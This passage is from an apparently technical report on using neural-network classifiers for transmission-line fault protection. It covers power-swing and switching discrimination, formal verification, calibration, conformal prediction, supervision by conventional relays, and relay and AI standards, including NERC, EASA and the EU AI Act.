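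A conventional relay distinguishes a power swing from a fault by how quickly R falls. Suppose it times the fall from 40 to 25 ohms. This takes 74 milliseconds during a swing in which δ advances by one full turn per second, but only a few milliseconds during a fault. With a timer set to 40 milliseconds, the relay blocks tripping for the swing and permits it for the fault. If the swing is twice as fast, the fall takes 37 milliseconds and the relay treats the swing as a fault, so engineers have to choose these settings for each network.

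Blocking creates a second problem, because a real fault can occur during a swing. An unbalanced fault produces negative- or zero-sequence current, which can lift the block. A three-phase fault is harder to recognise because, like a balanced swing, it produces neither.

### Why a model trained only on faults has no tested answer

In PROTECT-90, every sudden change in the waveforms is the start or end of a short circuit, so a network can score well by learning that any sudden change means a fault. The false indications after clearing, described earlier, suggest that even the settling transients at the end of a fault cause errors.

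The perceptron in the framework paper labelled only 3 of 117,286 pre-fault windows (0.0026%) as faults. Oelhaf and colleagues warn that this is not a false-trip probability, since the benchmark contains no inrush, capacitor switching or power swings. In their November assessment, they say the boosted-tree detector needs separate testing during such events, because some of its features measure sample-to-sample jumps and energy above 400 Hz, which switching also produces.

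These events can be far more common than faults. If an operator switches a nearby capacitor bank twice a day, the line goes through 730 such disturbances a year. A detector that tripped on 1% of them would cause about seven false trips on a line that has three faults a year.

### Studies that include other disturbances

Researchers have long trained classifiers to distinguish faults from disturbances that resemble them. *Data-driven Protection of Transformers, Phase Angle Regulators, and Transmission Lines* (2023) lists earlier work that used wavelets to find faults during power swings, and decision trees to separate internal transformer faults from inrush. *Event Cause Analysis in Distribution Networks using Synchro Waveform Measurements* (2020) used a convolutional network to separate capacitor switching, transformer energisation, ordinary faults and high-impedance faults. It reported satisfactory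 results but left the use of real-world data to future work.

The most detailed recent results concern power swings. In *Multi-Library Feature Engineering and Statistically Validated Classification for Power Swing Detection*, Bera, Pani and Patel (2026) simulated 4,845 events on a 9-bus system: 1,320 faults, 1,320 faults during a swing and 2,205 swings without a fault. They computed 3,286 features from one cycle of voltages and currents after each event, and kept 18. An ensemble of decision trees separated the three groups with 99.98% balanced accuracy, and a small neural network reached 99.87%.

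These scores show that one cycle can contain enough information to tell a swing from a fault, even when the fault occurs during a swing. But the test used only one window per event. A swing lasts many cycles and most resembles a fault when the two sources are furthest apart in phase angle, so a relay would have to classify every window correctly throughout the swing. The researchers also appear to have chosen the 18 features using all the data before splitting it for testing, which can inflate scores. They acknowledge that they tested only one small network under ideal conditions, without noise or a large share of inverter-based generation.

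A second classifier distinguished stable swings, which die out, from unstable ones, in which generators lose synchronism and operators may need to split the network. It misclassified about 45 of 1,170 stable swings and 3 of 1,035 unstable ones. If its output controlled splitting, most of its errors would split a network that was about to recover.

EvEMTBench, a benchmark by Oelhaf and colleagues, includes switching, but its event-detection task counts a switching operation as a positive, just like a fault. A model with a perfect score on that task would respond to every switching operation, whereas protection should not trip for one. The event-classification task is more useful for protection because the model has to name the event, so the results could show how often a model labels switching as a fault.

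When Oelhaf and colleagues ran their rule-based onset detector on the French field recordings, most of its false detections were switching operations or other transients with fault-like waveforms.

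## Checking and supervising a learned classifier

No training set covers every disturbance and sensor error a line will experience, so a utility needs ways to check a trained network and to limit the harm when it is wrong. Engineers can prove properties of the network before installing it, attach an uncertainty measure to its labels, reject inputs unlike its training data, or combine its output with that of a conventional relay element. Each method's guarantee depends on conditions that a power line may not meet.

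### Formal verification as a search for the worst input

Testing a network on a million windows shows how it labels those windows. Formal verification covers every input in a chosen range. Suppose a network labels a window "a to earth", and an engineer wants to know whether changing each sample by up to 1% of the peak could change the label. Let f(x) be the score for "a to earth" minus the highest other score. The question then becomes an optimisation problem over the range C of allowed inputs:

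γ = min f(x), for x in C

If γ is positive, no input in C changes the label. If it is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) points out that min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y), so a verifier can handle the "highest other score" as part of the network. With eleven classes there are ten score differences, and finding the smallest takes nine extra ReLUs.

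The ReLUs make the search hard. An exact method gives each one a binary variable b, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If a unit's input z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · b, y ≤ z − l · (1 − b)

The convolutions and the output layer are linear, so a mixed-integer solver can find γ exactly, given enough time. But if n ReLUs can each be either on or off, there are up to 2^n combinations, and the compact detector described earlier has about 20,000 ReLUs if its convolutions preserve the input's length. A narrow input range helps because it fixes many of the ReLUs on or off.

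A relaxed method drops the binary variables. It keeps the two lower limits on y and replaces the upper ones with a straight line:

y ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

The relaxed problem is much faster to solve but gives only a lower bound on γ. For example, if f = 0.25 + y1 − y2 and both units receive the same z, between −1 and 1, their outputs always cancel and the true minimum is 0.25. In the relaxed problem, at z = 0, y1 can be 0 while y2 is 0.5, which gives a bound of −0.25. Su and Zhao (2024) explain in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* that a negative bound does not settle the sign of γ.

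Splitting the range at zero removes the need for the relaxation, because both units are on when z is positive and off when z is negative. The minimum is 0.25 in each half. Modern verifiers such as α,β-CROWN make many such splits on graphics processors. Chevalier and colleagues say that the best verifiers can handle tens of thousands of neurons, so they should be able to verify the compact detector.

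### Verification in power systems since 2019

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, introduced formal verification to power-system applications. They used mixed-integer programming to find the ranges of inputs that a network classifies as safe or unsafe, and the small input changes that flip the label. Su and Zhao note that this approach is very slow for large networks, but *Closing the Loop* (2022) recommends exact methods as a promising direction for power systems because they give worst-case guarantees.

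Chevalier and colleagues later verified networks that set each generator's output. Their method was in some cases more than 100 times faster than a general-purpose solver. Su and Zhao trained a network to predict whether generators on a 500-bus system would stay in step after a disturbance. They verified its predictions over a range of loads and renewable output, and used the results to adjust the safety margin of the generator schedule.

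These networks take a snapshot of the grid's operating state rather than a waveform. Mederer, Kordowich and colleagues brought verification to protection with *Verification of neural network based power system protection schemes*, presented at a conference in Bilbao in April 2025. Graph networks, which may suit utilities that want one model for many lines, are harder to verify. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) notes that most existing methods handle only one type of graph layer and do not cover measurements on the connections between nodes, such as line flows. It extends verification to a network that uses measurements both at the nodes and on the connections.

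### Why a box around a waveform misses real faults

Verifiers usually search a box, in which every sample can vary independently by up to a fixed amount. A box around a fault waveform contains signals that no relay would receive, such as one whose samples are alternately too high and too low. The relay's low-pass filter would remove that pattern. If such a signal changes the label, verification fails for a reason that is irrelevant to operating the line. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Duong, Le and colleagues) describes the general problem that independent changes to each input do not represent changes that affect many inputs together.

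The box also leaves out real faults. At 6,400 samples per second, a 50 Hz current with a peak of 6,100 amperes changes by up to 300 amperes from one sample to the next. A box of ±1% of the peak allows a change of only 61 amperes, so it excludes the same fault starting one sample later. It also excludes the same fault with a resistance of 10 ohms instead of 8, which lowers the current by about 8%. Even if an engineer verifies the box around every test window, the next ordinary fault may fall outside all of them and so have no guarantee.

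Adding physical equations, such as the balance between generation and load, to the search rules out some impossible inputs. Standard verifiers do not accept such equations directly, so Chevalier and colleagues developed a way to add them to the quantity being minimised as penalty terms that the verifier adjusts.

For a short circuit, an engineer could search over physical quantities instead of samples. The simplified fault current from earlier can be rearranged as

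i(t) = (V / X) · [cos θ · (1 − cos ωt) + sin θ · sin ωt]

For a fixed reactance and start time, every inception angle θ gives a weighted sum of the same two curves, with weights cos θ and sin θ. A linear layer in front of the network could build the input window from these weights, so the verifier would have to search over only two numbers. Fault resistance and position are harder to cover because they do not enter the formula linearly, so the engineer would need many small ranges or extra bounds.

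Even then, the proof would apply only to the simplified circuit, not to a real arc or an inverter's control software. It would also show only that the label stays the same throughout the range, so a network that mislabels the whole range would pass unless someone had checked the label independently.

### Calibrated probabilities

A network that gives "a to earth" a probability of 0.94 should be right about 94 times in 100 such cases. If it is, engineers call its probabilities calibrated. Training does not ensure this, so they often fit a correction on separate data. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and c, to the network's score s:

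p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · s + c)))

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits any step-shaped curve that never falls as the score rises.

In their November assessment, Oelhaf and colleagues compared both corrections with leaving the probabilities unchanged, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a fault, 0 for none). Isotonic regression had the lowest, and therefore best, score in all 60 combinations of detector, random seed and data split. But the researchers scored the corrections on the same data they had used to fit them. Isotonic regression finds the non-falling curve with the lowest squared error on those data, and the alternatives are normally non-falling curves too, so they could not score lower. As Oelhaf and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison does not establish how well calibrated the detectors are on new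 faults.

Choosing a threshold on separate data does not guarantee that the false-trip rate will stay within budget either. In 17 of the 60 combinations, the rate on the test episodes exceeded the budget of 1 in 1,000, by a factor of up to 1.9. Those episodes came from the same simulated network, and calibration could be much worse on a different one. *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025), a paper on particle physics, similarly argues that Platt scaling and isotonic regression can improve calibration but guarantee nothing once the data shift.

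If wrong decisions had probabilities close to the threshold, another relay or a person could review them. The convolutional network missed 10.8% of the windows at fault onset, but only 3.9% of its onset decisions were within 0.10 of the threshold. A review of borderline cases would therefore have failed to catch misses in at least 6.9% of onset windows. The next decision usually corrects such a miss, but misses this far from the threshold would be dangerous if the network kept missing the same fault.

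### Conformal prediction with ten scores

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, and makes the set large enough to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. The engineer needs n labelled calibration examples that the network did not train on. Each gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave the correct class, so a high score means a poor prediction. To limit errors to a share α, the engineer sorts the scores and takes the one at position

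k = ⌈(n + 1) · (1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the ten sorted scores are

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60, 0.90

For α = 0.2, k is 8.8 rounded up to 9, so the cutoff is the ninth score, 0.60. The prediction set for a new window contains every class with a probability of at least 0.40. A window with a probability of 0.94 for "a to earth" gets one label. A window with 0.48 for "a to earth" and 0.45 for "a and b to earth" gets both. If three classes have about a third each, the set is empty.

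The rule works because a new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 11 places among the ten existing scores, so it has a 9 in 11 (82%) chance of being no higher than the ninth-lowest. This requires the new example and the calibration examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as if someone had drawn them all from the same pool. The network need not be accurate, but a poor one produces large sets.

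Guaranteeing a low error rate requires many calibration examples. With ten scores and α = 0.05, k is 11, so the threshold should be the eleventh-smallest score. No such score exists, so every prediction set must contain every class. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, at least 999 examples are needed before a set can exclude any class. Overlapping windows from one fault are too alike to count separately, so a line with three faults a year would take 333 years to supply that many. A utility would have to calibrate on simulated faults, and the guarantee would then cover only faults from that simulation.

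Exchangeability fails when conditions change. Suppose that after an inverter plant connects, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of only 0.30 in half of all faults. The score for those faults is 0.70, above the cutoff, so the sets contain the correct label at most half the time instead of at least 80%. The sets may not grow, because the classifier can be confident in a wrong class. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), which applies the method to a space launcher, warns similarly about data that differ from the calibration set. The cross-relay experiment described earlier suggests that such shifts can occur even between relays on one power network.

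The coverage guarantee also holds only on average over all windows. If 90% of windows are healthy and their prediction sets always contain "no fault", overall coverage can be 99% even though the sets for one fault in ten omit the true fault type. Calibrating each class separately fixes this but needs enough examples of every class.

A set of possible labels is often more useful to an engineer or operator than a forced choice. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses conformal prediction for railway faults and treats a single label as a confident diagnosis and several labels as a shortlist. The 99% guarantee applies to all sets together, so it does not hold separately for those with a single label. A relay also needs a rule for each possible set. For example, a set with "a to earth" and "a and b to earth" supports opening all three phases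 but not phase a alone, while a set that includes "no fault" gives no clear basis for a trip.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on ten fault types and "no fault" has to give one of those labels to transformer inrush or a broken sensor. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) calls this the closed-set assumption and describes it as an obstacle to safety-related use. With a separate score that estimates how familiar each window is, the system can reject the least familiar ones.

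The simplest choice is the highest softmax probability, but softmax discards useful information. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and so do scores of 0, −3 and −4. An energy score keeps the difference:

ln Σ exp(s(j))

This is 4.07 for the first window and 0.07 for the second, so a threshold of 2 would reject only the second. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) notes that energy scores have been more stable across networks than the highest probability, though most of the evidence comes from photographs.

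Other methods use the network's internal values. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes one that measures how far the last hidden layer's values are from those typical of each known class, then converts the distance into a probability of rejection. This may not work well for relays, because distances between hidden-layer values poorly predicted where false trips would increase in the cross-relay experiment.

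Training only on normal operation avoids the need for labelled faults. *Generative Modeling and Decision Fusion for Unknown Event Detection and Classification* (2025) does this with synchronised grid measurements, then groups the events it detects, including types absent from its training data. This suits control-room operators who want to know about anything unusual. In a trip circuit, abnormal measurements would be a poor reason to block the classifier, because every real short circuit produces them. The familiarity check therefore has to accept known faults as well as healthy windows.

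The threshold is the weak point of all these methods. An engineer can set it so that the system rejects 0.1% of familiar windows, but even that means frequent rejections when a model makes hundreds of decisions per second. The basic difficulty, as *Open-world machine learning* (2024) notes, is that unknown inputs are not available during training, so nobody can guarantee what share of them the system will reject.

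### What happens to the line when the model abstains

When a model used for diagnosis abstains, an engineer reads the recording instead. Oelhaf and colleagues ran a rule-based detector on French recordings, and 19 of its 33 medium-confidence detections in the reviewed sample were wrong. Sending all 33 to an engineer would have removed the 19 false detections from the automatic results, but the engineer would also have had to read 14 real faults by hand.

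Fault current keeps flowing on a live line while the model abstains. If abstaining blocks the trip and no other relay protects the line, slower backup relays elsewhere must clear the fault. If abstaining causes a trip, any unfamiliar but harmless switching operation could take the line out of service.

When the model abstains, a conventional relay usually makes the decision. The relay should run all the time, because starting it only after the model has spent 20 milliseconds on a window would delay the trip by that long. The line is then about as well protected during abstentions as it was before the model was added.

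But the model is likely to abstain in conditions that are also hard for the fallback. It may reject an unfamiliar inverter waveform and hand over to a phase selector that also makes errors on inverter waveforms, as one did at the wind farm in 2014. *A hybrid Protection Scheme based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kordowich, Jaworski and colleagues, 2022) proposed a central learned scheme with a decentralised fallback that is also learned. If both are trained on the same simulations, both could fail on a fault missing from those simulations. A utility should therefore measure the fallback's errors on the windows that the model rejects, not on all windows.

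### Sharing the decision with a conventional element

A conventional element can also check the network's decisions when the network does not abstain. Suppose the network misses 0.1% of faults and wrongly indicates a trip in 2% of other disturbances, while the conventional element misses 2% of faults and trips wrongly in 0.5% of other disturbances. The table below shows how combinations of the two perform if their errors are independent. The last row adds a third element that misses 1% of faults and trips wrongly in 1% of other disturbances.

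| Arrangement | Missed faults | Wrong trips |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.1% | 2% |
| Conventional element alone | 2% | 0.5% |
| Both must agree | 2.1% | 0.01% |
| Either may trip | 0.002% | 2.5% |
| Any two of three must agree | 0.023% | 0.035% |

When both elements must agree to trip, the chance of a wrong trip is 0.02 × 0.005, or 0.01%. The chance of a missed fault is 1 − 0.999 × 0.98, or 2.1%, because either element can block the trip. When either element can trip the line alone, a fault is missed only if both miss it, but an error by either one can cause a wrong trip. Two-of-three voting does well on both measures, but it needs a third element whose errors are also independent.

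Some limits hold even if the two elements' errors are not independent. When both must agree to trip, the wrong-trip rate cannot exceed that of the better element, here 0.5%, and the missed-fault rate cannot exceed the sum of the two elements' rates, 2.1%. When either may trip alone, the missed-fault rate cannot exceed 0.1% and the wrong-trip rate cannot exceed 2.5%. Letting the network block an existing relay therefore cannot increase the relay's wrong trips, but it could raise the missed-fault rate by as much as the network's own missed-fault rate.

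In the opposite arrangement, the conventional element must confirm the network's decision, so it should miss almost no faults but need not be selective. If it misses 0.01% of faults and responds to 20% of other disturbances, the pair misses 0.11% of faults and trips wrongly in 0.4% of disturbances. This cuts the network's wrong trips by a factor of five while adding very little risk of a missed fault.

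The sequence-current detector in the November assessment would be a bad choice for supervising the convolutional network. It gave no false indications before a fault, so requiring its agreement would have removed all of the network's false indications before a fault. But it missed 38.3% of developed-fault windows, so the two together would have missed at least that many.

### Shared sensors and shared errors

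Independence is doubtful when both elements use the same current and voltage transformers. A blown voltage-transformer fuse, for example, can give both elements measurements that resemble a nearby fault. Suppose such errors make both trip wrongly in 0.1% of disturbances, without changing either element's overall wrong-trip rate. If both must trip before the line is disconnected, the combined wrong-trip rate is then about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% in the table. Shared errors also reduce the benefit of letting either element trip the line. If a saturated current transformer makes both elements miss 0.05% of faults, the missed-fault rate for that arrangement rises from 0.002% to about 0.05%.

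A small correlation is enough to do this. With wrong-trip rates f1 and f2 and a correlation ρ between the errors, the chance that both trip wrongly is

f1 · f2 + ρ · √(f1 · (1 − f1) · f2 · (1 − f2))

With the rates above and ρ = 0.1, the result is again about 0.11%. To show that the rate is near 0.01%, a utility would have to rule out even a link this weak.

Separate transformers or separate transformer cores remove some common causes of error. Using a different physical principle, such as comparing the currents at the two ends of the line, removes others, but some remain because a disturbance on the line reaches every sensor. In the November assessment, both the convolutional network and the sequence-current detector gave most of their false indications just after a fault had cleared, when the waveforms were still settling, so multiplying their error rates would probably underestimate how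 often both are wrong at once. Running both on the same episodes and counting the joint errors is a better test.

### Waiting for a repeated indication

Persistence logic delays the trip until the model has repeated its indication. If the model decides every Δ milliseconds and the rule requires m indications in a row, the extra delay is at least

(m − 1) · Δ

Three indications 2.5 milliseconds apart span 5 milliseconds. The convolutional network in the November assessment first indicated the fault within 3 milliseconds in 95% of episodes, so with this rule a typical decision would still come within a 20-millisecond cycle, not counting processing time.

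Windows of 20 milliseconds that start 2.5 milliseconds apart share 87.5% of their samples, so an unusual waveform can easily cause several errors in a row. A false-trip rate of 0.122% per window would fall to about two in a billion for three windows in a row only if the errors were independent. To have no samples in common, two windows must start at least 20 milliseconds apart, and waiting that long would add about as much time as a conventional relay needs for its whole decision.

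A strict rule also restarts the count whenever the model's indication briefly drops out. Requiring three indications out of the last four tolerates one such gap. The extra tolerance would matter little for the convolutional network, whose longest run of missed windows in each test averaged 3.7 milliseconds. For logistic regression the average was 475 milliseconds, far too long for any such rule to tolerate.

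Chen, Chakraborty and Wang (2026), in *Inverter-Dependent Transmission System Protection Using a Joint Random Forest Classifier*, added a persistence check to a learned relay for a simulated line with a 14 MVA battery plant at one end. The relay examines one cycle of data every half-cycle and confirms a fault when two decisions agree on its type and location. Waiting for the second decision adds 8.3 milliseconds at 60 Hz. The relay confirmed all 871 test faults within 41.7 milliseconds, with an average of 20.2 milliseconds.

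Even with confirmation, the relay placed 44 faults in the wrong zone. Of these, 23 were between 80% and 120% of the line's length, but the relay placed them in the first 80%, where a distance relay would normally trip at once. Two overlapping windows can contain the same misleading evidence and so produce the same wrong answer. Every test case was a fault, so the study does not measure how many wrong trips confirmation would prevent during switching or inrush. Transformer inrush and power swings last for many cycles, and a model that misclassifies them as faults could easily keep doing so for longer than any acceptable delay.

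## What relays and AI systems must already prove

Before a conventional relay may trip a line, its manufacturer tests the design and the utility tests the installed device. The utility must then maintain the relay and investigate any incorrect operations while it is in service. A relay containing a neural network would go through the same process. Many of the tests would apply unchanged, but some are convincing only because engineers can predict how a conventional relay behaves between the tested conditions.

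### Type tests

A type test examines a sample of a product, and the result covers every unit built to the same design. The main international series for protective relays is IEC 60255. Some parts deal with hardware, such as resistance to vibration and electrical interference. Part 121 deals with distance protection, and its tests measure how accurately a relay keeps to its zones and how fast it operates for simulated faults under different conditions. Oelhaf and colleagues note that the inception angle is one of the conditions testers control.

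A relay with a neural network could undergo the same hardware tests as a conventional relay. It could also undergo the same fault tests, since the tester only injects waveforms and times the trip, but passing them would prove less. The manufacturer of a distance relay declares a characteristic, such as a reach of 32 ohms, and the tester tries faults just inside and just outside it. If the relay trips at 31 ohms but not at 33, its formula implies that it will also trip at 20 under the same conditions. A neural network has no such formula, so the fault at 20 ohms needs its own test. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report from the IEEE's committee of relay engineers, puts conventional relay testing at thousands of cases and calls for many more for learned functions.

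It is also unclear what would count as the "type" in a type test of a neural network. One relay design suits many lines because engineers enter each line's impedance as a setting, and the type test covers the permitted range of settings. Neural networks trained separately for each line have the same architecture but behave differently, so a test of one is weak evidence about another. A manufacturer could instead train one neural network for all lines and freeze its weights. A single type test would then cover every unit, but the neural network would have to generalise far better than the models in EvEMTBench, which often misidentified the fault type on unfamiliar power networks.

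### Hardware-in-the-loop tests

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a simulator models the power network in real time, typically in steps of about 50 microseconds. Amplifiers turn the results into voltages and currents at the relay's terminals. The relay's trip signal goes back to the simulator, which opens a simulated breaker, so the waveforms that follow depend on what the relay did. Playing stored waveforms into a relay tests its decision but not how the network responds to it.

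A hardware test can include a breaker that fails to open, a reclosure onto a fault that has not cleared, or the settling of voltages after a fault clears. The learned detectors in the November assessment gave most of their false indications while voltages were settling, and PROTECT-90 reproduces this settling only roughly. A hardware test also includes the filtering and processing delays that the published decision times leave out.

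A neural network needs no special treatment here except in the number of test cases. By the 3/n rule used earlier, about 3,000 independent cases without an error are needed to show at 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. At ten seconds per case, that takes just over eight hours. A limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 cases, or 35 days of continuous testing, and all of them might have to be repeated if the network is retrained.

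The result still depends on the simulated network. If the test uses the same inverter model as the training data, and that model is wrong, the relay can pass every test case and still fail on the real line.

### Settings and commissioning

Type tests are largely a matter between manufacturers and their customers. In North America, NERC's mandatory standards add duties for the owners of equipment on the bulk power system:

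| Standard | Main duty |
|---|---|
| PRC-027-1 | Coordinate protection settings and review them as fault currents change |
| PRC-023-6 | Set relays so that they do not trip lines because of heavy load |
| PRC-005-6 | Maintain relays, sensors, communication links, batteries and trip circuits at set intervals |
| PRC-004-6 | Identify misoperations, investigate their causes and correct them |

Under PRC-027, an owner can repeat the coordination study at least every six calendar years. Alternatively, the owner can compare fault currents with a baseline within the same period and repeat the study only where they have changed by 15% or more (ReliabilityFirst, *RF Protection System Workshop Presentations August 2024*, 2024). For a learned function, the equivalent of a new study would be to simulate the changed network and test the model on it.

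The 15% trigger could miss changes that matter to such a model. Suppose an inverter plant supplies 770 of the 10,000 amperes of fault current at a bus. Losing the plant's entire contribution would reduce the total by less than 8%. A firmware update that changed only the angle of the plant's current might barely affect the total.

It is also unclear whether the standard covers neural networks. It covers distance functions if engineers accounted for infeed (current that other sources add between the relay and the fault) or the magnetic coupling between parallel lines when setting their reach. A neural network has no reach setting, but its training data contain both effects.

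PRC-023 shows how much easier a formula is to check. By one of its criteria, a relay must not trip at 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating, with the voltage at 85% of normal and the current 30 degrees behind it. For a 230 kV line rated at 1,000 amperes, that corresponds to an impedance of

0.85 × 230,000 / (√3 × 1,500) = 75 ohms

An engineer can compare this number with the relay's characteristic on paper. To check a learned detector, the engineer would have to run many windows of heavy load through it or formally verify its behaviour over a range of them. Balanced load depends on few physical quantities, so this is one of the more practical uses of formal verification.

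During commissioning, technicians inject test currents and voltages, check that each phase reaches the right input with the right polarity, and confirm that the relay energises the correct trip coil. A learned function needs the same checks. However, simple test sets often produce clean sine waves that jump from normal to fault values without the decaying offset of a real fault. A conventional relay is designed to handle these signals, but a network's training data may include only realistic transients. Technicians would also need to replay simulated or recorded faults and compare the network's output with the correct labels.

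### Maintenance and misoperations

PRC-005 sets a maximum maintenance interval of six calendar years for unmonitored relays and twelve for digital relays that check themselves and raise an alarm when they fail. Technicians maintaining a digital relay mainly verify its settings, inputs and outputs, and measurement accuracy. They do not recalibrate the algorithm, because software does not wear out.

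A neural network could pass this maintenance unchanged. A checksum would confirm that its weights are the approved ones, and a few injected waveforms would confirm that the inputs work. But these tests would not detect that the grid no longer matched the training data. An inverter's control code, for example, can change several times in twelve years. Detecting such a mismatch requires a review of grid conditions, closer to what PRC-027 calls for.

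A learned function may also run on a substation server instead of in a relay. *SPCWG 61850 Whitepaper Update* (Udren, 2025) describes a NERC group's work on how such server-based protection fits the legal definition of a protection system. According to *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026), the group expected a final draft for internal review by the end of 2026. Changing the maintenance standard is slow. Ndusorouwa reports that the first draft of its next version, which concerns other equipment, received only 35% approval.

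After a breaker operates, PRC-004 generally gives the owner 120 days to determine whether its protection misoperated. Once the owner finds a cause, it has 60 days to write a corrective action plan or explain why it cannot act. In the 2014 wind farm case, engineers could trace the wrong phase selection to one current angle and the selector's tolerance. With a neural network, they could reproduce the wrong label by replaying the recording if they had kept the exact weights and the waveform at the right sampling rate. That would show which function failed, but not which other faults would produce the same error.

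The reporting system would also need attention. Its cause categories include incorrect settings and relay failures, but neither describes a correctly installed neural network that misclassifies a fault. Ndusorouwa expects a planned change to the misoperation form to take about two years, with a new template possible in early 2028.

### When retraining makes a new product

Protection engineers already distinguish between changing a relay's settings and changing its firmware. A new setting stays within a range the manufacturer has tested, but new firmware can alter the relay's logic, so the manufacturer repeats the tests whose results could change.

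Changing a neural network's trip threshold resembles a settings change. A higher threshold can only reduce the number of windows in which the network indicates a fault, so an engineer knows the direction of the effect. Retraining is closer to installing new firmware because it can change the label of any window. Suppose a network makes ten errors in 10,000 test cases, and five after retraining. If all five are new, retraining has halved the error rate but introduced errors in five cases that the old network classified correctly. The acceptance test should therefore compare the two versions case by case.

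The cautious approach is to treat each retrained network as a new version and repeat all the functional tests, but to keep the earlier hardware test results. No widely adopted protection standard specifies what testing a retrained network needs. Oelhaf and colleagues propose their seven-dimension framework as a step towards certification, not as a certification procedure.

A network that keeps learning in service would be much harder to approve than one with fixed weights. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, point out that a network with fixed weights behaves deterministically, so engineers can verify it before use. One that keeps learning needs checks while it runs. PSRC warns that retraining after every change in the grid could take a relay out of service and leave equipment unprotected. On a line with two independent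 relays, a utility could update one while the other stayed in operation.

### What general AI assurance adds

Relay standards are designed for decision rules written by engineers, so they contain little about training data. Guidance for AI systems covers some of what is missing, but none of it sets an acceptable missed-trip rate for a power line.

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. It helps a utility mainly by making somebody responsible for the model throughout its life, including its suppliers and its retirement. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announces a version for critical infrastructure, which is meant to cover deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation and testing. One of the note's examples is a plant-monitoring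 system that watches for conditions outside "verified regions of validity".

That last idea fits a learned relay well, since a model tested only up to 10 ohms of fault resistance has an obvious boundary. "Fail-safe" is harder to apply. A railway signal can turn red when it fails, but a relay has no equivalent, because tripping and not tripping can each be unsafe.

In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the data cover them, keep the test data independent, and verify the model again after installing it on its final hardware. The second verification matters for relays because a manufacturer may round a network's weights so that it fits on a small processor, which can change decisions near the threshold.

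EASA divides AI applications into assistance to a human, cooperation between human and machine, and advanced automation. Its 2024 guidance covers the first two. Diagnosing a fault for an engineer or advising an operator would fall within those categories, but automatic tripping resembles advanced automation. A utility could therefore use the guidance's data requirements for a tripping system without claiming that the guidance supports automatic tripping.

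UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, requires a safety case and continued monitoring of the assumptions behind it. It does not prescribe a technology or a pass mark. The most useful requirement it adds for a learned relay is to monitor measurable warning signs in service, such as a rise in disagreements with the conventional relay, that could reveal a problem before a misoperation.

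When Zhang and Li reviewed the field in 2019, IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, did not recommend AI techniques for safety functions, which made it a poor fit for neural networks. None of the 83 studies of testing and verification they examined focused on defence against common-cause failures. That gap is serious for protection because a learned element and its conventional supervisor often share the same current transformer.

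A 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC, TR 5469, sorts AI components into three groups: those that existing safety standards can cover, those that need additional measures, and those for which no adequate measures are known. A small network with fixed weights, paired with a conventional element that must agree before the relay trips, might belong in the second group. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot certify a relay against it.

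### The European AI Act

The AI Act is the only law among these documents. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it treats AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of certain infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. *AI Act Documents*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

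A model that can trip a line would probably qualify as a safety component, because its purpose is to protect people and equipment, while one that labels recordings days later probably would not. A model that advises operators is harder to classify, since a wrong label could lead someone to re-energise a faulted line. The European Commission's draft guidelines apply the infrastructure category only if several conditions are all met, which McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls a narrow gateway. The Commission says the examples in the guidelines are not exhaustive, and the 2026 amendment changed the definition of a safety component, so a utility should check the model's intended use against the new wording.

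As of December 2026, the AI Act's high-risk obligations do not yet apply. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the category that includes electricity supply (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products that fall under certain EU safety laws (Leaseurope, a leasing-industry federation). Relays would probably fall under the earlier date, because the Act's list of product laws does not include the main ones for ordinary electrical equipment.

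The obligations include risk management, suitable training data, event logs, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For automatic tripping, oversight would have to mean approving the model beforehand, reviewing its decisions afterwards and being able to switch it off.

The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. A manufacturer could therefore specify in advance how it will retrain a network and which tests the new version must pass. Retraining with an unplanned type of data or for a different use would be more likely to require a new assessment.

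### What grid bodies recommend

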